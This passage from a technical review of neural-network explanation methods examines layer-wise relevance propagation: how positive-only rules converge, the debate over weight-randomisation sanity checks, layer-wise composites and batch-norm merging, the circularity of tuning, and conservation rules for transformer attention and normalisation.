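The cosine test is strong evidence because it leaves the trained network intact and changes only the relevance that enters from above. But in convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine separately at each location, so a value near 1 doesn't rule out changes in the relative brightness of different parts of the heatmap. For the positive-only rule, the first test mostly rules out such changes, since whole heatmaps for different classes were nearly identical.

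### Why some rules escape

LRP-0 remains sensitive to later layers because it keeps negative contributions, so it equals gradient times input in a ReLU network. DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a reference input, such as a blurred image, and passes the differences back. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but positive relevance can become negative when it passes through a negative weight, and vice versa.

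Sixt and colleagues tested whether this exchange mattered by removing it from DeepLIFT, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The altered method converged about as fast as the positive-only rule. This is the best evidence that mixing signs prevents convergence, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

A few negative shares aren't enough to prevent convergence, which still occurred with the alpha-beta rule at $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 4 weakened the convergence on VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisier. The small network above shows the same trade-off, with scores of 0.57 and 0.43 for the milder setting and 6.93 and −5.93 for the stronger one. The next section examines a common remedy, composites that use LRP-0 in the top layers.

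Gibaru and Nyiri found a similar divide on VGG-16, where every rule they tested except LRP-0 ranked the pixels in almost the same order for the two most likely classes. Some of that agreement may be correct, because these classes are often similar animals or objects. A heatmap that is sensitive to the class also isn't necessarily good at finding important regions. LRP-0, the only rule that clearly distinguished the classes, was the one that ranked patches hardly better than chance. Its heatmap was also the least stable, changing by 1.5% after adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001, compared with about 0.1% or less for the other rules.

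Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers took so long to notice the problem. When a heatmap looks unreasonable, researchers can easily blame the network. Most images in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object, so researchers don't see that the heatmap for a second object would be the same. And low-level features are enough in some applications, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where the whole brain is affected and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

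The rule is still used. Otsuki and colleagues used it for ResNets, and *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) uses it to find the pixels relevant to a chosen class, applying it in every layer except the first. If the backward pass has converged in such a network, choosing another class would barely change the heatmap.

### The dispute over randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight-randomisation test that Sixt and colleagues used. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, the gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but the guided backpropagation heatmaps hardly changed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the original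 code had kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps identical when the earliest layers were randomised, but they confirmed that the method is insensitive to the later layers.

The results for gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With signed scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With absolute values it stayed high, and the bird in the photograph was still visible. The input is a factor in every score, so its outline remains even when the gradient is meaningless. LRP-0 behaves the same way in ReLU networks, so whether it passes the test also depends on whether one compares signed scores or absolute values.

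Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in a network that had learned nothing about digits in general. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced similar pictures. They concluded that people can't judge by eye whether an explanation depends on the model.

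In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, give two main reasons against using the test to rank methods.

First, noise improves the score. SSIM includes the covariance between the two heatmaps as a factor, so two unrelated noise patterns have a similarity close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which is part of why gradient-based methods get good scores.

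The second is that some of what a faithful explanation should show stays the same when the upper layers are randomised. Write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no $g$ can respond to it either, so the pixel's score should be zero both before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have stayed similar too.

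Large activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as any activation in a second group of the same size, and the weights are random with a mean of zero. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan K$$

which is about 3% for $K = 10$. The parts of an image that strongly activate the lower layers therefore probably remain important after randomisation.

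To show that the randomisation test conflicts with other evidence, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 regions that each method scored highest in an image with blurred patches, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. The class score fell substantially more when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation had done much worse than those last three methods on the randomisation test.

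These arguments are convincing against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change, but they don't refute the convergence result. Inherited irrelevance and large activations explain why heatmaps before and after randomisation should have something in common, but not why two random relevance vectors should reach a cosine similarity above 0.99 in an unaltered network. The class test also leaves the network unaltered. Noise could make a method look better than it is on that test, but it can't explain why the positive-only heatmaps for two classes are nearly identical.

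The good results on blurred patches are also compatible with convergence. In the small network with input $(2, 1)$, the shared pattern ranks the inputs correctly for output 1 and incorrectly for output 2. If most photographs show one main object and a test uses only explanations of the predicted class, a shared pattern that highlights the object will score well. The error would appear only when someone requests an explanation for a second class.

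Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's parameters should affect its explanations, and they still allow the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check for this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further, claiming that low similarity after randomisation suggests the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test can't support this, since explanations made of random noise would also give low similarity.

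*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a different objection, showing that the outcome depends on the data. Its networks were trained on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The heatmaps of both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and differed from those of a random network. However, the trained and random networks differed in every layer, so a method that is insensitive only to the later layers could pass because of differences in the early ones.

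### Do these heatmaps show the information a model uses?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, defend such heatmaps by interpreting them differently. They argue that the positive-only rule and guided backpropagation show the input information a model uses in its decision, and that it is a mistake to read the result as a score for each input.

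Their argument starts with a network that has one hidden layer and random weights. Each active ReLU neuron has a weight vector that points roughly in the same direction as the input. The sum of many such vectors, multiplied by positive factors, is close to the input because the other directions average out. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a large number of neurons whose weights favour no direction. The ordinary gradient also includes negative factors, which spoil the resemblance. They also prove that if the relevance at the hidden layer resembles the activations there, the result at the input resembles the input more closely than if the relevance were random. This second theorem assumes that the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

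On this account, randomising the upper layers changes the heatmaps little because random weights make them resemble the input just as well. VGG-16 with random weights closely met the second theorem's assumptions. The trained network met them less well, and its heatmaps resembled the input less. They kept the edges of a bird but lost the leaves and branches behind it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this loss to the background not activating neurons in the higher layers.

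Zheng and colleagues ran three experiments to show that their theory predicts more than the earlier ones. The first addressed a theory by Nie and colleagues, which covers only guided backpropagation and assumes normally distributed random weights. Zheng and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights from three distributions. The heatmaps resembled the input about as closely with a ring-shaped distribution, which favours no direction, as with a normal one. The resemblance was much weaker with a uniform distribution, which favours some directions. This supports their claim that the weights need not be normally distributed, as long as they favour no direction.

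In the second experiment, they set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The heatmaps then lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, who they say claimed that heatmaps stay the same under any change to the top layers. But removing nearly all the weights can leave zero columns and columns that don't overlap, and the convergence theorem excludes both cases.

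The third experiment tested whether large activations cause the insensitivity. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two heatmaps differed when the pass started from a low layer but were the same when it started from a high layer. This suggests that large activations aren't the main cause. For the positive-only rule, the result also fits rank-one convergence, which makes different starting vectors lead to the same pattern.

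Zheng and colleagues fed guided backpropagation heatmaps back into a ResNet-18 classifier as if they were images, to check whether the heatmaps contained the information the model needs. The classifier's original predictions were more often correct when it responded similarly to the heatmap and the image, so comparing the two responses could help identify unreliable predictions. But this comparison is too easy a test of the explanation, because an exact copy of the input would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

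In the small network at $(2, 1)$, the positive-only rule gives 71% of the relevance to $x_1$ and 29% to $x_2$, close to the inputs' own proportions of 67% and 33%. This is a reasonable picture of what the network carries forward, since the network passes both inputs through all its layers. But it is the wrong explanation of output 2, which doesn't use $x_1$ at all.

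## Choosing rules layer by layer in image networks

LRP-0 produces noisy heatmaps in deep networks, and positive-only rules produce heatmaps that are not specific to the class being explained. Composites are meant to avoid both problems by using different rules in different layers. Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network, but by 2019 composites had become common practice. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues point out in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that composites had until then been justified by how their heatmaps looked.

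### The standard composite

Most composites for image classifiers follow the same pattern:

| Part of the network | Usual rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers near the output | LRP-0, or epsilon with a small $\varepsilon$ | These rules keep the negative contributions that help distinguish one class from another. |
| Convolutional layers | Gamma, positive-only, or alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ | These rules limit the growth of large scores that nearly cancel. |
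| Pixels | $z^B$ or flat | Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing, which the gamma and alpha-beta rules don't allow for. |

Class scores, like pixels, can be negative, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues give this as a second reason to avoid the alpha-beta rule near the output.

Bermúdez Schettino's Berlin master's thesis, *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2022), describes two recipes for VGG-16. The first uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, epsilon with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ in the upper convolutional layers, gamma with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the lower ones, and $z^B$ at the pixels. The second uses gamma in all the hidden layers and lowers $\gamma$ in steps from 0.5 near the pixels to 0 near the output. The usual argument for using epsilon in the middle layers is that it suppresses irrelevant variation where many filters are stacked. Zhang and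 colleagues note that nobody has rigorously validated such intuitions.

In the small network from the previous section, output 1 is a copy of $x_1$, but at $(1, 1)$ the positive-only rule divides the relevance almost equally between the two inputs. A composite with LRP-0 in the top two of the five mixing layers and the positive-only rule below gives $x_1$ a score of 0.519 and $x_2$ a score of 0.481. With LRP-0 in the top four, the scores are 0.667 and 0.333. Each remaining positive-only layer divides the difference between the scores by three, so LRP-0 has to be used in all five mixing layers to give $x_1$ all the relevance.

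The positive-only rule is safer in convolutional layers because neurons far apart in the image share no inputs. If LRP-0 assigns relevance to the part of the last convolutional layer that responds to a dog, most of that relevance should stay near the dog as it propagates back to the input. The composite can still lose information about which features of the dog mattered, since the positive-only rule mixes the channels at each location.

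### Merging batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the values in each channel. Once training is over, the numbers in these layers are fixed, so the layer only multiplies and adds:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = g\,(z - m) + s$$

Here $m$ is the stored mean, $g$ is the learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation, and $s$ is a learned shift. If $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ comes from a linear or convolutional layer, one layer with weights $g w_i$ and bias $g(b - m) + s$ can replace both that layer and the normalization layer. Restructuring a network in this way without changing its function is called canonization.

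Batch normalisation is merged into the preceding layer because most propagation rules depend on how a function is divided into layers. Suppose a neuron computes $x_1 - x_2$ at $(9, 10)$, which gives −1, and batch normalisation then adds 3, for an output of 2. In the merged layer, $x_1 - x_2 + 3$, the contributions are 9, −10 and 3, so the positive-only rule assigns 1.5 to $x_1$, 0 to $x_2$ and 0.5 to the bias. If the layers stay separate, the contributions to the batch normalisation layer are −1 from the neuron and 3 from the added constant, so the same rule assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the inputs. LRP-0 assigns 9 to $x_1$ and −10 to $x_2$ in both cases, because it is equivalent to gradient times input, which depends only on the function.

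Batch normalisation is easy to merge into a convolution in VGG and ResNet networks, where it directly follows one. In a DenseNet, each block collects the outputs of all earlier blocks, normalises them, applies a ReLU and then applies a convolution, so the ReLU separates the normalisation from the convolution that follows. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues solved this in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023) by swapping the normalisation and the ReLU. They replaced the ReLU with a function that cuts off at the value that the normalisation maps to zero, then merged the normalisation into the next convolution.

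The tests covered three sets of rules on four networks trained on ImageNet, using photographs from 50 classes. Faithfulness was measured by blurring regions in order of relevance and calculating the area over the perturbation curve. Merging raised faithfulness in eight of the twelve combinations of rule set and network, left it unchanged in three and lowered it in one.

Faithfulness rose most for the positive-only rule on DenseNet-121, from 0.15 to 0.31. Before merging, many DenseNet heatmaps concentrated on small groups of pixels, which made them sparse but not faithful. Faithfulness fell only for the alpha-beta rule on EfficientNet-B0, from 0.29 to 0.20, while sparseness rose slightly. Canonization is therefore a sensible default, but its effect needs checking for each network and rule.

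### Composites against uniform rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues made the first quantitative comparison in 2019. They explained CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, which often show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on 50,000 from ImageNet, which have one label each. Their measure was the share of positive relevance inside the box around the object, and a weighted version that corrects for the size of the box:

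$$\mu = \frac{R_{\mathrm{in}}}{R_{\mathrm{total}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{\text{area of image}}{\text{area of box}}$$

| Rule | Pascal VOC, $\mu_w$ | Pascal VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat at pixels | 2.72 | 0.532 | 1.90 | 0.714 |
| Composite, positive-only | 2.66 | 0.539 | 1.70 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.13 | 0.480 | 1.35 | 0.632 |
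| Alpha 2, beta 1 throughout | 1.84 | 0.452 | 1.70 | 0.706 |
| Positive-only throughout | 1.49 | 0.403 | 1.61 | 0.699 |
| Same score for every pixel | 1.00 | 0.322 | 1.00 | 0.547 |

On Pascal VOC, both composites clearly beat every uniform rule. On ImageNet the advantage was much smaller, and by the unweighted measure the positive-only composite did slightly worse than the positive-only rule applied in every layer. This makes sense if composites mainly help tell classes apart, since a heatmap that highlights every object does well when the image contains only one.

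The study didn't test whether the best-localised heatmaps were also the most faithful. Kohlbrenner and colleagues did find that the class score fell more when they covered the object in a photograph than when they covered an equal area of its surroundings. This makes localisation a reasonable proxy for faithfulness on these networks, although the experiment tested the networks rather than the heatmaps.

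The experiments by Pahde and colleagues partly fill the gap. They tested the positive-only rule in every layer and a composite called EpsilonPlus, which uses epsilon in the fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers. With batch normalisation merged, the composite was more faithful on all four networks, but only by 0.01 to 0.03.

The composite had a much larger effect on class sensitivity. On VGG-16, the similarity between heatmaps for the correct class and a random other class was 1.00 under the positive-only rule and 0.54 under the composite. On ResNet-18, which has a single fully connected layer, the similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.70. The removal test tracked only the score of the correct class, so its results reflected little of this improvement.

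### A benchmark where the uniform rule won

The composite had no advantage on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes introduced in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" comes with a mask showing exactly which pixels belong to the sphere.

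They trained a network with four convolutional layers, a separate module for reading the question, and several fully connected layers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They then scored heatmaps in two ways:

- **Mass accuracy** is the share of all relevance that lies on the object.
- **Rank accuracy** takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the object has and calculates the share that lie on it.

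Using the positive-only rule in all hidden layers and $z^B$ at the pixels gave the best scores, 0.85 for mass and 0.72 for rank. Using the positive-only rule at the pixels as well lowered these to 0.80 and 0.69. A composite with epsilon in the last three layers matched the best setting or did slightly worse. Extending epsilon to all the fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer did very badly. Merging batch normalisation did not improve the results.

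The location of relevance is especially good evidence of faithfulness for questions about colour, because the answer is only on the object. On those questions, the best setting and the composite both put 87% of the relevance on the object.

The measure still provides little information about the signs and sizes of scores. Before calculating mass accuracy for LRP, Arras and colleagues squared the scores in each pixel's three colour channels and added the squares. Squaring removes the signs and gives large scores more weight. If two pixels have scores of 3 and 1 in a single channel, the first holds 75% of the relevance before squaring and 90% after.

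Arras and colleagues also argued that their results are evidence against the convergence theorem, at least for a network of 12 layers, because a rule it covers performed so well. But the theorem concerns what happens when only the output being explained changes, whereas their benchmark varies the question and explains only the predicted answer. A different question changes the network's activations, and so changes the shares under the positive-only rule.

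Pahde and colleagues ran that test on the same type of network with the winning rules. Heatmaps for different answers had similarities of 0.98 to 1.00, which agrees with Sixt and Landgraf's comparison of right and wrong answers.

Their removal test gives limited information on whether the best-localised setting was also the most faithful. With batch normalisation merged, that setting scored 0.52 on simple questions and 0.46 on complex ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.45 for the positive-only rule applied at every layer. They didn't include a composite that uses the epsilon rule near the output.

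### Whether the criteria favour the same rules

Pahde and colleagues scored the same ImageNet heatmaps for sparseness, location, stability and faithfulness, so their experiments allow the most direct comparison. A heatmap is stable if small random changes to the input barely change it, and stability is the measure closest to low noise. The table shows the winners after merging batch normalisation, and location is measured by the share of relevance inside the box. "Alpha-beta" is a composite built around the rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

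| Network | Sparsest | Best localised | Most stable | Most faithful | Least faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Alpha-beta | Alpha-beta | Positive-only | Alpha-beta and EpsilonPlus (0.39) | Positive-only (0.36) |
| ResNet-18 | Alpha-beta | Alpha-beta | Positive-only | Alpha-beta (0.32) | Positive-only (0.29) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Alpha-beta | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonPlus | EpsilonPlus (0.30) | Alpha-beta (0.20) |
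| DenseNet-121 | Alpha-beta | Alpha-beta | Positive-only | Alpha-beta and EpsilonPlus (0.33) | Positive-only (0.31) |

The best-localised rule was the most faithful, or tied for it, on every network. Sparsity predicted faithfulness well on three networks, but on EfficientNet the sparsest rule was the least faithful. The most stable rule was the least faithful on the three networks other than EfficientNet. A heatmap that barely depends on the class is less likely to change, so it can be stable without being informative. But most of the differences in faithfulness are small, and three options are too few to establish a general pattern.

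Pahde and colleagues also ran a finer search on VGG-13. They divided its layers into four groups, tried six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in each, and tested every combination with and without merged batch normalisation, for a total of 2,592 settings. High values of $\gamma$ in the lowest layers generally improved faithfulness, localisation and sparseness, which supports the usual advice to reduce noise there. But each measure had a different best combination. The value of $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers mostly affected class sensitivity, while its value in the lowest layers mostly affected stability. These trends are averages over the settings of the other groups, so they may not hold for a particular combination.

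The best setting can differ even between two versions of the same faithfulness test. In his 2022 thesis, Bermúdez Schettino tried 256 settings for each of his two recipes on VGG-16. To test them, he removed patches of 8 by 8 pixels and filled each gap with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. With the four-rule recipe, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.27 when he removed the most relevant patches first and about 0.14 when he removed the least relevant first. He explains that removing the least relevant patches first tests negative scores, which a high $\gamma$ suppresses.

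The first value is close to the recommended 0.25. The best $\varepsilon$ was about 1 in both orders, but this was the largest value he tried, so a larger one might have done better. He used 50 photographs from one class, the axolotl, and didn't measure sparsity or location. His conclusion that no setting is best for every purpose is well supported, but the best values he found may not apply to other classes.

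In 2025, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grid with an evolutionary search called EVO-LRP. It draws 100 candidate settings at random, scores them, shifts the sampling distribution toward the better ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. Each candidate uses the same rule in every layer of VGG-16 but a separate parameter for each layer. Searching over rules for each layer as well didn't consistently improve the results, possibly because there were too many combinations.

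As the section on sparsity described, the tuned epsilon rule was sparser but less faithful than LRP-0, while the alpha-beta rule showed almost no conflict between sparseness and faithfulness. Tuning the alpha-beta rule for sparseness alone gave a slightly less sparse result than tuning it for both. A search for sparseness alone should find a result at least as sparse as a joint search does, so differences of this size aren't meaningful.

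The heatmaps tuned for sparseness traced the outlines of objects and sometimes left out the inside, while those tuned for faithfulness covered broader regions. Zhang and colleagues don't report how faithful the sparseness-tuned setting was, a result that would show more directly whether the two criteria conflict.

### The circularity of tuning

If researchers try hundreds of settings, keep the one with the best faithfulness score, and then cite that score as evidence that LRP is faithful, their argument is partly circular. The score can be too high because the setting suits the particular images or metric used to choose it.

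Testing on new images guards against the first problem. Bermúdez Schettino chose and scored his settings on the same 50 photographs. Arras and colleagues say that they tuned on their benchmark without a separate test set. They then applied the chosen settings to complex questions, where LRP still reached 0.82 for mass and 0.64 for rank on the strictest mask. This is good evidence that the settings also work on new questions, although the scenes and the measures were the same.

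Zhang and colleagues tuned on 64 photographs and evaluated on the ImageNet validation set of 50,000. They don't say whether they excluded the 64 from the evaluation, but an overlap that small could hardly affect the averages.

The second problem is that the faithfulness measure used by Zhang and colleagues takes the absolute value of a correlation, so an attribution with all its signs reversed gets the same score. A search that maximises this measure can therefore choose rules that reverse the signs, and testing them on new images with the same measure would not reveal the error. The comparison with other methods was also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues tuned LRP for each measure but did not tune its competitors. Arras and colleagues were fairer in this respect, since they tuned every method on the benchmark.

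The example neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, shows the difference between the two safeguards. Suppose we tune $\gamma$ at $(10, 9)$ to minimise the infidelity for full removals, which gives $\gamma = 0.1$, as in the section on noise. We then evaluate this value at a new input, $(10, 5)$, and with a second test that uses 5% reductions.

| Input | Rule | Infidelity, full removals | Infidelity, 5% reductions |
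|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 9) | LRP-0 | 40.5 | 0 |
| (10, 9) | Gamma 0.1 | 20.3 | 0.05 |
| (10, 5) | LRP-0 | 12.5 | 0 |
| (10, 5) | Gamma 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.002 |

At the new input, the tuned rule again predicts full removals better than LRP-0 does, though by a smaller margin, and $\gamma = 0.5$ would have done better still. In the second test, LRP-0 does better than the tuned rule at both inputs, so the tuned rule is better only at predicting full removals, which is what we tuned it for.

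A second test is most useful if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of blurring them would check whether the result depends on the method of removing pixels, but both versions use only the order of the scores. Testing whether the scores predict the size of each change would add more, as would using a planted shortcut or explaining a second class in the same photograph. If a tuned setting wins the first test on new images but fails the second, its advantage is specific to the first metric. Winning both would make the case for it much stronger, provided that nobody used the second test to choose between settings.

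Researchers adopted the standard composite, EpsilonPlus, because its heatmaps looked better, and Pahde and colleagues later found that it beat the positive-only rule on removal curves in all four networks. They compared existing composites that hadn't been tuned for this test, so the result isn't circular, but the gain was small. The winning setting on CLEVR-XAI had a slight advantage on removal curves but was almost insensitive to the answer being explained.

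Pahde and colleagues also suggest tuning LRP to imitate a slower method such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. This would make the tuning target explicit. Close agreement on new images would then show that LRP is a faster substitute for SHAP on that network, but whether Shapley values are the right explanation would remain a separate question.

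## Conservation rules in transformers

Gradient times input conserves relevance in a ReLU network without biases but usually not in a transformer, so researchers have designed rules to restore conservation. These rules also block or weaken some of the routes through which an input affects the output, so any improvement in faithfulness could come from restoring conservation or from changing those routes.

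### Attention, normalisation and gating

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention layers let the tokens exchange information. Each token gets a query, a key and a value, all of them linear functions of its numbers. The layer compares one token's query with every token's key, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values:

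$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of a key. The entries of $Z$ are the logits, and the entries of $A$ are the attention weights.

Layer normalisation keeps activations on a common scale. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

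The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the epsilon rule.

Gating multiplies one signal by another, as in the LSTMs of the first section. Attention is also a kind of gating, because it multiplies the values by weights that depend on the input.

### Why gradient times input fails to conserve

Suppose that multiplying all the inputs of a function by $t$ multiplies its output by $t^k$. Differentiating both sides of $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$ with respect to $t$, and then setting $t = 1$, gives a result known as Euler's theorem:

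$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\, f(x)$$

The left side is the sum of the gradient times input scores, so these scores add up to $k$ times the output.

| Function | $k$ | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network without biases | 1 | the output |
| Normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Product of two factors that depend on the input | 2 | twice the output |
| Attention without the softmax, $QK^\top V$ | 3 | three times the output |

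Normalisation has $k = 0$ because doubling every input also doubles the standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Many language models normalise just before their output layer, so the scores of the values entering that step add up to almost zero, however large the output is.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, calculated the loss for a nonzero $\epsilon$. The fraction of relevance that survives layer normalisation is

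$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{var}(x)} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{var}(x)}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about a thousandth of a percent is left.

Attention with a softmax has no fixed $k$, because scaling the inputs also changes how sharply the weights favour the largest logit. Ali and colleagues show that the total relevance of the inputs exceeds that of the outputs by

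$$2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the head's output for token $j$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the logits $q$ and the token vectors $x$, weighted by token $j$'s attention. They state the result for centred inputs, but differentiating with respect to $t$ as above gives the same term without that assumption. The term is rarely zero, since the logits are computed from the same token vectors. Ali and colleagues argue that some attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, may therefore get too much or too little weight in the explanation. This is a better argument for conservation than the total alone, because it concerns how relevance is divided between parts of the network.

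### Freezing the factors

Ali and colleagues restore conservation with two rules that treat the factors that break it as constants during the backward pass. Their method later became known as CP-LRP.

For attention, the weights $p_{ij}$ computed in the forward pass act like the fixed weights of a linear layer:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

All relevance goes through the values. The queries and keys get none.

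For layer normalisation, the standard deviation becomes a constant. Only the subtraction of the mean remains, and that is linear. If $N$ values go into the mean, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac{1}{N})}\, R(y_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

Neither formula needs separate code. Both can be implemented by having the software treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when it computes gradient times input. This takes no longer than computing the ordinary gradient. Ali and colleagues report that their method outperformed all existing methods on most tasks in perturbation tests on text, images and molecules.

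The scores are now the exact gradient times input of a different function, one with fixed attention weights and normalisation factors. Whether they describe the original function better depends on the case. The table compares two small normalisations without $\epsilon$. The first applies layer normalisation to the inputs 3 and 1 and gives a first output of 1. The second divides the inputs 3 and 4 by the length of the input vector, without subtracting the mean, and gives a first output of 3/5.

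| | Layer normalisation: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Division by length: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 2, 0 | 0.6, −0.4 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0 | 0.38, −0.38 |
| Factor frozen | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.6, 0 |

Freezing the factor makes the scores add up to the output in both cases. In the first case, it also predicts the effect of removing inputs much better than gradient times input does. The gradient is zero there because layer normalisation always turns two numbers into 1 and −1, in an order that depends only on which is larger. In the second case, gradient times input is more accurate overall. The second input affects the first output only by making the vector longer, and freezing the length leaves this effect out of the scores.

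For division by length, the two attributions differ by a simple amount. Gradient times input subtracts from each frozen score the quantity

$$f(x)\,\frac{x_i^2}{\sum_m x_m^2}.$$

These corrections sum to the whole output, but in a wide layer most of them are tiny. Freezing the factor therefore hardly changes the scores of most inputs, though it can greatly change the scores of a few very large activations.

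### AttnLRP

Freezing the attention weights leaves out part of a token's influence, because a token can matter by directing attention as well as by supplying a value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that stopping relevance at the softmax avoids the problem of explaining nonlinear operations instead of solving it. It also aims to explain the parts of the network that compute the attention weights, which get no relevance under CP-LRP.

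Their method, AttnLRP, first divides the relevance of each product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ equally between its two factors:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

In practice a small constant in the denominators keeps them away from zero. The relevance of the attention weights then passes through the softmax to the logits:

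$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R(A_{ji'})\Big)$$

Finally, the relevance of each logit is halved between the query and the key in the same way as above.

The halving corrects for $k = 2$ in a product. It also matches the Shapley value when the reference is zero, because the factor added second contributes the whole product, and each factor is second in one of the two possible orders.

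The softmax rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual logits, so it equals gradient times input for that step. The expansion generally leaves a remainder that belongs to no input. Achtibat and colleagues treat this remainder as a bias and acknowledge that its share of the relevance "technically violates the conservation property" unless the bias counts as an extra neuron. They say that many decompositions conserve relevance, and that a faithful one should also approximate the original function as closely as possible.

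A small attention head shows how much relevance the remainder can absorb. It averages two values, $v_1 = 10$ and $v_2 = 2$. The first value's logit is an input $s$, and the second's is 0. With $s = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and the output is 9.2.

| | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $s$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 9 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 12.4 |
| Gradient times input | 9 | 0.2 | 1.58 | 10.78 |
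| CP-LRP | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 5.39 |

Setting $s$ to zero makes the two weights equal and lowers the output from 9.2 to 6. CP-LRP misses this effect completely. AttnLRP captures it, but understates all three effects and assigns 3.81 of the 9.2 to the implied bias. Gradient times input is the most accurate here, although its scores sum to more than the output.

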